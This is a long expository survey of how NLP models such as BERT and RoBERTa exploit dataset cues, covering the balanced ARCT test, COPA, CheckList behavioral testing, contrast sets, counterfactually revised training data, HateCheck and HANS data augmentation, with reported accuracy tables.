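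Most of the negated claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the rest. The new test set, which Niven and Kao call adversarial, combines the original and mirrored examples, for a total of 888. Each warrant is the right answer once and the wrong answer once, so every word in the warrants has a productivity of exactly 0.5, and a warrant's truth is no longer a clue to the answer.

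BERT scores each warrant separately, together with the claim and reason, and picks the one with the higher score. If a model doesn't use the claim, it gives each warrant the same score in the original and mirrored versions. It therefore picks the same warrant both times and gets one of the two examples right, so its accuracy is 50% whatever cues it has learned. As expected, Niven and Kao's models without the claim scored at most 50.2%.

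With the full argument, BERT could have done better by changing its answer when the claim changed. If it gets both versions right in a share *s* of the pairs and both wrong in a share *t*, its accuracy is

accuracy = 1/2 + (s − t)/2

BERT either rarely switched warrants when the claim was negated, or switched about as often when its first choice had been wrong as when it had been right. Its median accuracy was 50.5%, so the share of original and negated argument pairs in which it switched from a right choice was only one percentage point higher than the share in which it switched from a wrong one. In its best run, which scored 53.3%, the difference was 6.6 points.

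Niven and Kao also tested models trained on the original data and report that all of them did worse than chance. This would make sense if the scores are for the mirrored examples alone, because a model that ignores the claim and picks the correct warrant in 71% of the originals would be right in only 29% of the mirrored versions. The same model would get 50% on the combined test set, so scores below chance there would be puzzling.

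### Which training data did BERT use?

In a correction published with their code, Niven and Kao explain that they trained BERT on the original claims and added copies with the warrants swapped. Only the validation and test sets contained negated claims. According to the paper, however, BERT scored 50% after training on mirrored examples. That would be strong evidence against BERT, since it would have failed to learn the task even from data in which the warrants contained no cues. The file names in their instructions match the correction, so the paper's description is probably left over from the earlier version.

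"Swapped" most likely means that they reversed the order of the two warrants and changed the label to match. Habernal and colleagues had doubled their training data in this way. Reversing the order doesn't change which warrant is correct, so "not" would still have had a productivity of 0.65 in training. BERT would then have been trained on data full of cues and tested on data where those cues were useless. On this reading, its score of 50% shows that BERT relied on cues when they were available in training, but not that it would have failed to learn the task without them.

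Niven and Kao left negated claims out of training because these claims allow cues that combine the claim and the warrant. For example, a model could pick the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the other warrant if it doesn't. This rule gets both versions of the Google example right without reasoning about monopolies. Mirroring cannot neutralize the rule because it uses the claim. The correction mentions such cues as a remaining problem, which suggests that models trained on negated claims had scored above chance.

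Habernal and colleagues had already added mirrored examples to the training data of their own small neural models, and the models then did no better than guessing. They suspected that the models could not distinguish a claim from its negation because the wording is so similar.

### Later models on the balanced test

In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco et al. (2021) fine-tuned five newer models on the balanced data, with five seeds each. They report a productivity of 0.5 for each of the most common words in the warrants, across training and test data combined, so their training data must have included the negated claims.

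| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 81.5% | 1.1 points |
| COMET(BART) | 79.0% | 0.5 points |
| T5-Large | 74.3% | 0.6 points |
| BART-Large | 65.5% | 15.4 points |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.0% | 7.1 points |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as the larger BERT model and nearly the same number of weights, but it scored more than 30 points above BERT's median. The improvement could come from RoBERTa's longer pretraining, the negated claims in its fine-tuning data, or both. Branco and colleagues did not test BERT, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

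Branco and colleagues also repeated the experiments with incomplete arguments. Without the claim, RoBERTa scored 50.0%. Without the reason, it scored 78.5%, compared with 83.1% for the full argument. COMET(BART), a model with extra training on a database of everyday knowledge, lost only 1.3 points when the reason was missing. They take this as a strong sign of shortcuts. Memorization is an unlikely explanation because none of the test examples shared long passages with the models' pretraining text.

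Their search for single words and word pairs that predict the answer found nothing useful, but it covered only the words in the warrants, where mirroring guarantees a productivity of 0.5. It could not find cues that depend on the claim, such as matching one "not" with another.

A model that achieves high accuracy without the reason may not be using a shortcut. In the Google example, a person can tell that "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" supports the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly, even without the reason, which is that people are free to choose. Other examples do need the reason, such as the argument that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one, even though most people drink it as children. The warrants there, "milk is similar to marijuana" and "milk is not marijuana", make little sense without the reason. Testing people on claims and warrants alone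 would show how often the reason is needed, but Branco and colleagues did not do this.

When a program searched for small word substitutions that would change RoBERTa's answers while roughly preserving the meaning, the model's accuracy fell by 35.5 points on ARCT and by 20.2 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. These drops exaggerate how fragile the model would be under ordinary rewording, because the program looks for its weak points.

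The other experiment is more favourable to RoBERTa. After fine-tuning only on CommonsenseQA, it scored 62.7% on the balanced ARCT test. That training could not have taught it cues specific to ARCT, so it must have brought some useful knowledge from elsewhere. The further 20 points it gained from training on ARCT could come from learning the task, from claim-and-warrant cues, or from both.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models without fine-tuning. For each warrant, they joined the reason, the warrant and the claim into one text and computed the average log probability that the model gave to each word. They then chose the warrant with the higher average. BERT-large scored 47.7% on the original test and 51.7% on the balanced one, while RoBERTa-large scored 54.3% and 59.9%. None of the nine models did worse on the balanced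 version, which is what one would expect if the cues mattered only after a model had learned them in fine-tuning. Pretrained BERT seems to have had little ability on ARCT, at least by this measure.

Niven and Kao wanted the balanced version to replace the original, but researchers still use the original. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for large language models such as GPT-4.1, includes it under the name "warrant identification". The paper lists the input as a claim and two warrants, without the reason. In its main tests, the models receive instructions and at most four examples, so they have far less opportunity to learn the dataset's cues than BERT had with 1,210 training examples.

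### COPA and balanced training

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) did train BERT on balanced data in a similar study, *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*. They used COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, a test of everyday causal reasoning in which a model reads a premise and picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. For the premise "The woman hummed to herself", the possible causes are "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous".

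COPA also has cues, but each is weak. The word "a" has a productivity of 0.575 and a coverage of 0.212, so a rule based on it would score 51.6%. RoBERTa scored 59.6% when trained on the two alternatives without the premise. Kavumba and colleagues called a test example "easy" if RoBERTa got it right without the premise in all three runs, and "hard" otherwise. This gave 190 easy and 310 hard examples.

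To balance the training set, five fluent English speakers wrote a new premise for each of its 500 examples, intended to make the other alternative correct. For example, if the premise is "The woman trembled", the better explanation is that she was nervous. Each alternative is then right once and wrong once, as in the mirrored ARCT data. When crowdworkers checked 100 examples from each set, their majority vote was right on all 100 original examples and 97 from the balanced set.

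Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT and RoBERTa models on each training set and tested them on COPA's original 500 test examples. Because balancing doubles the training set, they also tried a balanced set of the original size. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Training data | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original, 500 examples | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
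| BERT | Balanced, 500 examples | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | Balanced, 1,000 examples | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original, 500 examples | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, 500 examples | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, 1,000 examples | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After training on the original data, BERT scored 12 points higher on easy examples than on hard ones. With 1,000 balanced examples, the gap almost disappeared and overall accuracy fell by only two points, less than the 2.7-point standard deviation across the original runs. BERT had used the cues when they were available but could do nearly as well without them. The small gain on hard examples is less certain because it came mainly with the larger training set.

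Balanced training prevents BERT from learning which words tend to appear in correct alternatives, but BERT can still learn which words in a premise go with which words in an alternative. Those associations may be most of what COPA requires. An older method based on how often words occur near each other scored 71.4%, only about three points below BERT after balanced training.

Kavumba and colleagues suggest that BERT did so much better on COPA than on balanced ARCT because COPA relies on such associations, while balanced ARCT calls for more knowledge and more complex reasoning. Results without fine-tuning support this explanation. BERT-large's original next-sentence classifier, which judges whether one passage follows another, scored 65.0% on COPA. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, using a different method, reported a BERT-large score of 51.7% on balanced ARCT.

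Their other explanation is that BERT is insensitive to negation. The two versions of an ARCT argument often differ by a single "not" in the claim, whereas the balanced COPA examples have new premises such as "The woman trembled". A model that treats a claim and its negation alike cannot distinguish the two versions of such an ARCT argument.

The training data could also explain much of the contrast. BERT learned COPA from balanced examples, but for ARCT it apparently learned from examples that still contained the cues. A fair comparison would require training BERT on ARCT's negated claims as well, and checking that it did more than match "not" in the claim with "not" in the warrant.

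## CheckList and contrast sets

HANS and the balanced version of ARCT each test for a shortcut that researchers already suspected. A model could pass both and still have weaknesses nobody had thought to look for. *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed working through a list of language skills and writing several small tests for each. The approach comes from software engineering, where behavioral testing means checking a program's outputs on chosen inputs without looking at its code. Other researchers started from real test examples and edited each one just enough to change the correct answer.

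### A matrix of skills and test types

CheckList arranges possible tests in a matrix, with capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and other irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency.

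| Test type | What the tester does | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple inputs with known labels | The model gives the right label | "The food is not poor" is not negative |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not matter | The prediction stays the same | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a known effect | The prediction changes accordingly | Add "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make it more positive |

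Minimum functionality tests are easy on purpose. HANS contains some sentences that confuse people, but nobody needs to reread "The food is not poor."

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so they work on unlabeled text. Ribeiro and colleagues count an invariance test as failed only if the prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. A model that calls every tweet negative would pass all the invariance tests, which is one reason to use the other types too.

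### From a template to a failure rate

Suppose a tester wants to check negation in sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. She starts with "I didn't love the food", which should be negative, and turns three parts of it into slots:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

She then lists options for each slot:

- negation: didn't, can't say I
- positive verb: love, like
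- thing: food, flight, service

A program generates every combination of the options, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all with the expected label "negative". The failure rate is the share of sentences to which the model gives a different label. If a model labels the six sentences with "didn't" correctly but labels all six with "can't say I" as positive, its failure rate is 6/12, or 50%.

To help with longer lists, the CheckList software blanks out a word and shows RoBERTa's suggestions. For "I really ___ the flight", these are "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester keeps the ones that fit. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from the negation template.

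The failure rate depends on the lists. If the tester in the example adds two more negations that the model handles well, it fails on 6 of 24 sentences, and its failure rate drops to 25%.

One of Ribeiro and colleagues' reading comprehension tests shows how large this effect can be. They gave the larger BERT model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the man was not the doctor, BERT wrongly picked him 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly picked her only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the error rates were 4.0% for the man and 60.5% for the woman. An average over the template would mostly reflect the tester's mix of names and jobs, and would hide the stereotype behind the errors.

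### Sentiment: what 92.7% and 94.8% leave out

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models after fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 92.7% and RoBERTa's was 94.8%. The table gives some of the two models' failure rates on CheckList.

| Test | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjective | That cabin crew is extraordinary. | 0.0% | 0.2% |
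| Negated negative | The food is not poor. | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negated positive, with words in between | I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Question answered "no" | Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Neutral | That is a private aircraft. | 94.6% | 81.8% |
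| Negated neutral | This aircraft is not private. | 98.4% | 95.4% |

The last two rows are a poor measure of language skills. SST-2 has no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. Fine-tuning on two labels does not train a model to give such middling probabilities. BERT failed 94.6% of the neutral sentences without negation, so its 98.4% failure rate on the negated ones is little evidence that it has trouble with "not".

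The other negation tests don't have this problem. They accept either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor" and for sentences ending in "but it wasn't", so a model fails only if it clearly favors "negative". BERT failed on 84.8% of the sentences with a negation at the end.

The benchmark scores showed little sign of this. About 18% of SST-2's validation sentences contain a negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right. A film review with "not" in it usually has other words that reveal the writer's opinion, so a model can often find the label without working out what "not" applies to. RoBERTa scored only 2.4 points higher than BERT on the SST-2 sentences with a negation, yet it failed just 7.2% of the tests with a negation at the end. But Ribeiro and colleagues report no repeated runs, and scores on HANS varied widely with the random seed, so some of the difference between the two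 models may be due to chance.

The commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon did even worse, failing between 90% and 100% of the tests with a negation at the end. The companies advertise these services for social media, yet they failed on tests written in the language of airline tweets.

The services passed a simple fairness test by labeling sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. BERT always labeled such sentences negative if the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive if it was Asian or straight. BERT had no neutral label, so it had to choose positive or negative, but it did not have to choose differently for different groups. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that passing tests this simple does not mean the services are fair.

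### Question pairs: two names in a different order

The second task was to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. BERT scored 91.1% on the benchmark and RoBERTa 91.3%, both better than people, but their failure rates on CheckList were often very high.

| Question pair | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mark Wright a photographer? / Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer? | Different | 78.4% | 78.0% |
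| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm? | Different | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| How to become "a person who is not biased" / how to become "a biased person" | Different | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| How to become "a positive person" / how to become "a person who is not negative" | Duplicate | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | Duplicate | 81.8% | 100.0% |
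| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | Different | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Duplicate | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Different | 97.4% | 100.0% |

RoBERTa scored perfectly on simple negation but failed 88.6% of the "not negative" cases, which makes the perfect score less impressive. A model that answers "different" whenever only one question contains "not" would pass the first test and fail the second.

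The failures on "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and on Danielle and Alyssa resemble the lexical overlap heuristic in HANS, since the models labeled questions as duplicates when they shared nearly all their words. But BERT and RoBERTa also failed most of the tests about Nicole and Heather and about Anna and Benjamin, which a model that relied on overlap alone would have passed because "duplicate" is the correct answer.

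The two tests that only swap names gave the strangest results. A model that ignored whether the relation was "related to" or "hurting" would answer "duplicate" for the same share *s* of pairs in both tests. It would fail 1 − *s* of the Nicole pairs, which are duplicates, and *s* of the Sean pairs, which are not, so its two failure rates would add up to 100%. BERT's add up to 153% and RoBERTa's to 200%. Their answers must have depended on the relation, but in the wrong direction, with "duplicate" given more often for the Sean pairs than for the Nicole pairs.

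Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that neither model can handle changes in who does what or swaps between active and passive. This describes the results fairly, but the tests do not show which rule the models followed. The questions are very short and name two unknown people, and a failure rate of exactly 100% may be partly due to the wording of a particular template.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tested word order on longer and more natural sentences. Its opening example contrasts "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". The Quora data has about 400,000 pairs, but the two sentences use exactly the same words in only about 1,000 of them, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Much as in MNLI, word overlap gives the wrong label in very few training examples.

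To make more pairs, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that swaps words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, such as two places or two adjectives, and keeps the version that a language model scores as most natural. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" turns into "Can a good person become bad?" People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning. PAWS includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

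BERT scored 90.5% on the ordinary Quora test and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only about 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that always answers "paraphrase". *Out of Order* (2020) reports the same weakness in a RoBERTa model that had 91.12% accuracy on the Quora data but labeled "Does marijuana cause cancer?" and "Does cancer cause marijuana?" duplicates.

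Zhang and colleagues then added 11,988 PAWS pairs to BERT's training data. Its accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0%, and its score on the ordinary test stayed at 90.5%. BERT could have made part of this gain without using word order. A model that learned to reject pairs with near-total overlap would score about 69%, and Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, reached 67.4% with the same training. The roughly 16 points BERT scored above 69% are better evidence that it had started to use word order.

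### Do testers find more with a list?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies of CheckList. In the first, they spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own sets for negation and emojis, and it had fixed many bugs reported by customers. It came up with about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some tested things Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as opinions in hashtags like "#IHateYou". The team found many previously unknown bugs. The study had no comparison group, so five hours of testing by another method might have worked as well.

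In the second study, eighteen people with experience in natural language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, each had two hours to test a BERT model fine-tuned on Quora question pairs. Six got no guidance and served as a control group, six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and the template software. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests.

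| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the list of capabilities. The templates multiplied the number of examples per test by 40 but added only 0.7 bugs per person, which is less than the variation within either group. The participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, and the last row counts those rated at least 3 out of 5. When someone who had written no tests rated the same bugs, the totals were nearly identical.

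### Contrast sets

Template sentences can be unlike anything in a model's training data, which can make it unclear why the model fails on them. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) avoided much of this problem in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* by starting from real test examples. An expert makes one or more small edits to an example that usually change its correct label. The original and edited versions share most of their wording, including any cue words, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to give them all the same answer.

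In one negative film review, for instance, the premise is "promising" but the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the premise is "perfect" and the film "creates a deep connection". Gardner and colleagues advise experts not to check a model's answers while they edit, because the set would then reflect that one model's quirks.

Apart from accuracy on the edited examples, they measure consistency:

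consistency = (sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original) / (all sets)

They built contrast sets for ten datasets. Performance was lower on the edited examples in all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. These are four of the results:

| Dataset and task | Model | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
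| PERSPECTRUM: whether a statement supports a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| UD English: what a prepositional phrase belongs to | A parser older than BERT | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Each IMDb set pairs an original review with a version edited to reverse its sentiment. BERT classified at least one of the two correctly in practically 100% of pairs (93.8% for originals + 84.2% for edited reviews − 77.8% for both). In about 22% of pairs, it got only one right, which means it gave the same verdict on a review and on its reversal.

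The parser did this far more often. For example, it had to decide whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and in "They demanded talks with great urgency". By the same calculation, it got exactly one of the two right in 76% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues infer that it had a fixed preference for each combination of words and almost entirely ignored what followed "with". Since the same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test, ordinary evaluation would probably have missed this.

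Consistency figures for different datasets are not comparable, because larger contrast sets are harder to get entirely right. BoolQ has nearly five edited questions per set. If RoBERTa's errors there were independent, its consistency would be about 16%. Its actual consistency is 59.0%, so the errors cluster in certain sets.

The edited examples could also be harder for everyone. To check, Gardner and colleagues had team members who had not written the edits answer at least 100 original and 100 edited examples from each of four datasets. Their score fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, where BERT's fell by 9.6. Their largest drop was 6.8 points on Quoref, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the model's score fell by 15.1. Added difficulty therefore explains some of the model's loss on Quoref but hardly any of BERT's on IMDb.

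For most of the datasets, a contrast set of about 1,000 examples took roughly one person-week to build. Gardner and colleagues say such sets have only negative predictive power. A contrast set can reveal that a model separates the labels incorrectly, but a model that passes may still fail on edits the set doesn't include.

### Training on revised examples

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers make similar edits and used them for training as well as testing. Workers revised IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For example, they added sarcastic quotation marks, replaced "fascinating" with "expected", or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

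The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so a word like "horror" appears in both a negative original and its positive revision, and it no longer predicts the label in the combined data. Mirroring the arguments in ARCT works the same way, except that only the claim changes.

Kaushik and colleagues trained simple classifiers that count words. On 1,700 original reviews, one of them learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Its accuracy was 80.0% on other original reviews but 51.0% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy fell much less on the revised reviews.

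| BERT's training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and their revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 93.2% | 93.9% |

With 3,400 training reviews, replacing half of the originals with revisions lowered BERT's accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points and raised it on revised ones by 9.0. Some of this gain may come from BERT using the workers' editing habits as new cues. A BERT model trained to tell original reviews from revised ones was right 77.3% of the time, so the revisions do have a recognizable style.

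Tests on text that no worker had edited are more convincing. BERT trained on the mixture did better than BERT trained on 3,400 originals: 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

For inference, Kaushik and colleagues used pairs from SNLI. Some workers revised only the hypothesis, and others revised only the premise. Both groups wrote one revision for each of the two labels that the original pair did not have.

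| BERT's training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The two kinds of revision affect a hypothesis-only classifier differently because of cue words in the hypothesis. When a worker revises the premise, the hypothesis keeps its cues, which now point to the wrong label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on 500,000 SNLI pairs scored 69.0% on the originals but 15.4% on revised premises, far below chance. When a worker writes a new hypothesis, it can contain the usual cues for its new label, such as a negation for a contradiction. The same classifier scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses.

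BERT's results follow this pattern. On revised hypotheses, it did better with a large amount of ordinary data than with a small amount of revised data. On revised premises, it scored ten points higher after training on 8,300 mixed pairs than after training on 60 times as many ordinary pairs. The revised pairs contradict the cues that more data from the same source would repeat. However, the mixture lowered BERT's score on original pairs by 4.3 points, probably because some of the original score came from cues that no longer worked.

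Revisions are expensive. Workers took about four minutes to revise a sentence and five to revise a review, and earned $10,778 in total. Gardner and colleagues did not train their models on contrast sets, because the examples could have given the models additional simple rules to exploit.

### HateCheck and later test suites

CheckList won the best overall paper award at the 2020 ACL, a major conference on language processing. Other researchers soon wrote checklists for particular tasks. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) introduced one for natural language inference with 184,000 examples.

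*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of tests for hate speech detection. To decide what to test, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. Several complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hateful remarks in order to condemn them. HateCheck has 18 tests of hateful content and 11 of harmless content that resembles it, with 3,728 examples in all. Five annotators checked every example, and Röttger and colleagues dropped the unclear ones along with others from the same templates. They also varied the wording within each test, because Zhou and colleagues had traced unstable scores on sets like HANS to near-identical sentences.

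Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned two BERT models, each on a different collection of tweets. The models correctly classified only 12.8% and 12.0% of harmless sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". They got 26.6% and 32.9% right when a post quoted hate in order to denounce it. On neutral statements that mention a group, such as "I live with two immigrants", the first model scored 20.6% and the second 58.7%. The models have the same architecture, so Röttger and colleagues think the training data probably explains the difference, though the random seed may also have played a part.

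SiftNinja, a commercial service, got 96.2% of the negated sentences right. It also labeled 91% of the hateful examples harmless, so it seems to have scored well on negation mostly because it rarely labeled anything hateful.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied them to a chatbot.

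In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models on Quora question pairs and evaluated them on 53 tests from the original CheckList. Every model scored above 89% on the benchmark, but none exceeded 95% on even half of the tests, and on seven tests none exceeded 60%. BERT was not among the 19 models, so these failures are not limited to BERT.

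They also used contrast sets to test Flan-T5-11B, a model that follows written instructions, and found that its consistency was much lower than its score on the original examples. Some gap is inevitable, because a model can't get a whole set right without getting the original right. A comparison with earlier models is more informative. Consistency had improved a good deal on four datasets, including IMDb, but on others, such as BoolQ, it had not risen as much as the score on the original examples.

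Later work has tried to reduce the labor of writing tests. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists the difficulty of designing templates as one of CheckList's drawbacks and describes tools that use language models to help. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), a language model proposes the skills to test and writes the tasks as code. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) has a model design families of tasks and then summarize where the tested model did surprisingly well or badly. This could reveal weaknesses that no person would think of. But the tasks a model invents may contain mistakes, whereas a tester who writes a template such as "I didn't love the {thing}" knows the right label for every sentence it produces.

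Racharak et al. (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, apply CheckList's approach to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without fine-tuning. Invariance tests suit this setting because they need no labels, only a way to tell whether two outputs agree. A classifier's predicted labels can be compared directly, but judging whether two free-text answers mean the same thing often takes a second model. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) warns that such judges tend to favor longer answers and can be influenced by the order in which the answers are presented. It recommends combining model judges with fixed rules, human review and repeated runs.

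## Where the shortcuts come from and what removes them

BERT could fail on HANS for two reasons. It may lack the grammatical information it needs, such as which noun is the subject, or it may have that information but not have learned to use it for inference during fine-tuning on MNLI. Fixing the first problem would take a different model or more pretraining, while fixing the second would take only different fine-tuning examples. Junghyun Min, McCoy and colleagues call the first explanation "representational inadequacy" and the second "missed connection", and they test both in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They add that each could be right about some constructions.

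McCoy and colleagues already leaned toward the missed-connection explanation when they introduced HANS. Their fine-tuned BERT got every subject-object swap wrong, but they cited Yoav Goldberg's 2019 finding that the same pretrained model did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. They thought it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased this ability, because it uses far less text than pretraining.

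This argument is suggestive but incomplete. A model has to find the subject of one sentence to choose between "is" and "are", but it has to compare who did what in two sentences to reject a swap, and it might manage one without the other.

### Adding HANS-like examples to MNLI

To test whether better training data alone would remove the shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS templates, none of them identical to a test pair. They added these to MNLI, which made it about 8% larger, and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the new pairs.

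ESIM did almost as well as BERT on HANS. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell by more than six points. Its architecture is the obstacle, whereas BERT and ESIM can both learn to separate the HANS pairs. ESIM had no large-scale pretraining, so a model can score near-perfectly without prior knowledge of grammar. With about 1,000 examples of every template, a model could learn which label goes with each one.

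McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each of which left six templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six. These are some of BERT's results:

| Template left out | Correct label | BERT trained on MNLI only | BERT with the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
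| Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. → The lawyers advised the manager. | Entailment | 100% | 96% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | Non-entailment | 49% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | Entailment | 100% | 3% |
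| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

The adverb results are the best evidence for a missed connection. The same experiment left both adverb templates out of the added data, yet BERT usually distinguished "probably" from "certainly", so it must have learned something about these words elsewhere.

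Other results show BERT learning cruder rules. When the added data had no "unless" or "because" sentences of this type, BERT rejected nearly all of both, so its 100% score on "unless" doesn't show that it could tell the two apart. When the added data had only entailed passives, BERT accepted every non-entailed one, and when it had only non-entailed passives, BERT rejected every entailed one. It seems to have learned a single label for all passives.

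Over all 30 left-out templates, BERT's accuracy averaged 56% on the non-entailed ones and 73% on the entailed ones, compared with 12% and 97% after training on MNLI alone. The improvement partly transferred to new constructions, but some of that transfer came from BERT answering "entailment" less often.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another group's dataset of comparisons, such as between a nasty cat and a nasty dog. The two sentences in each pair share all their words, but the dataset's vocabulary and grammar differ from HANS. The full set of added examples raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suspect that length matters because most HANS sentences are short.

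### A few hundred swapped sentences

Thirty thousand examples could teach BERT a lot of new grammar, but Min and colleagues used far fewer. If BERT already has the grammatical information and only fails to connect it to the task, a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others too. If it lacks the information, it should need many examples of each construction, and training on one should help little with the others.

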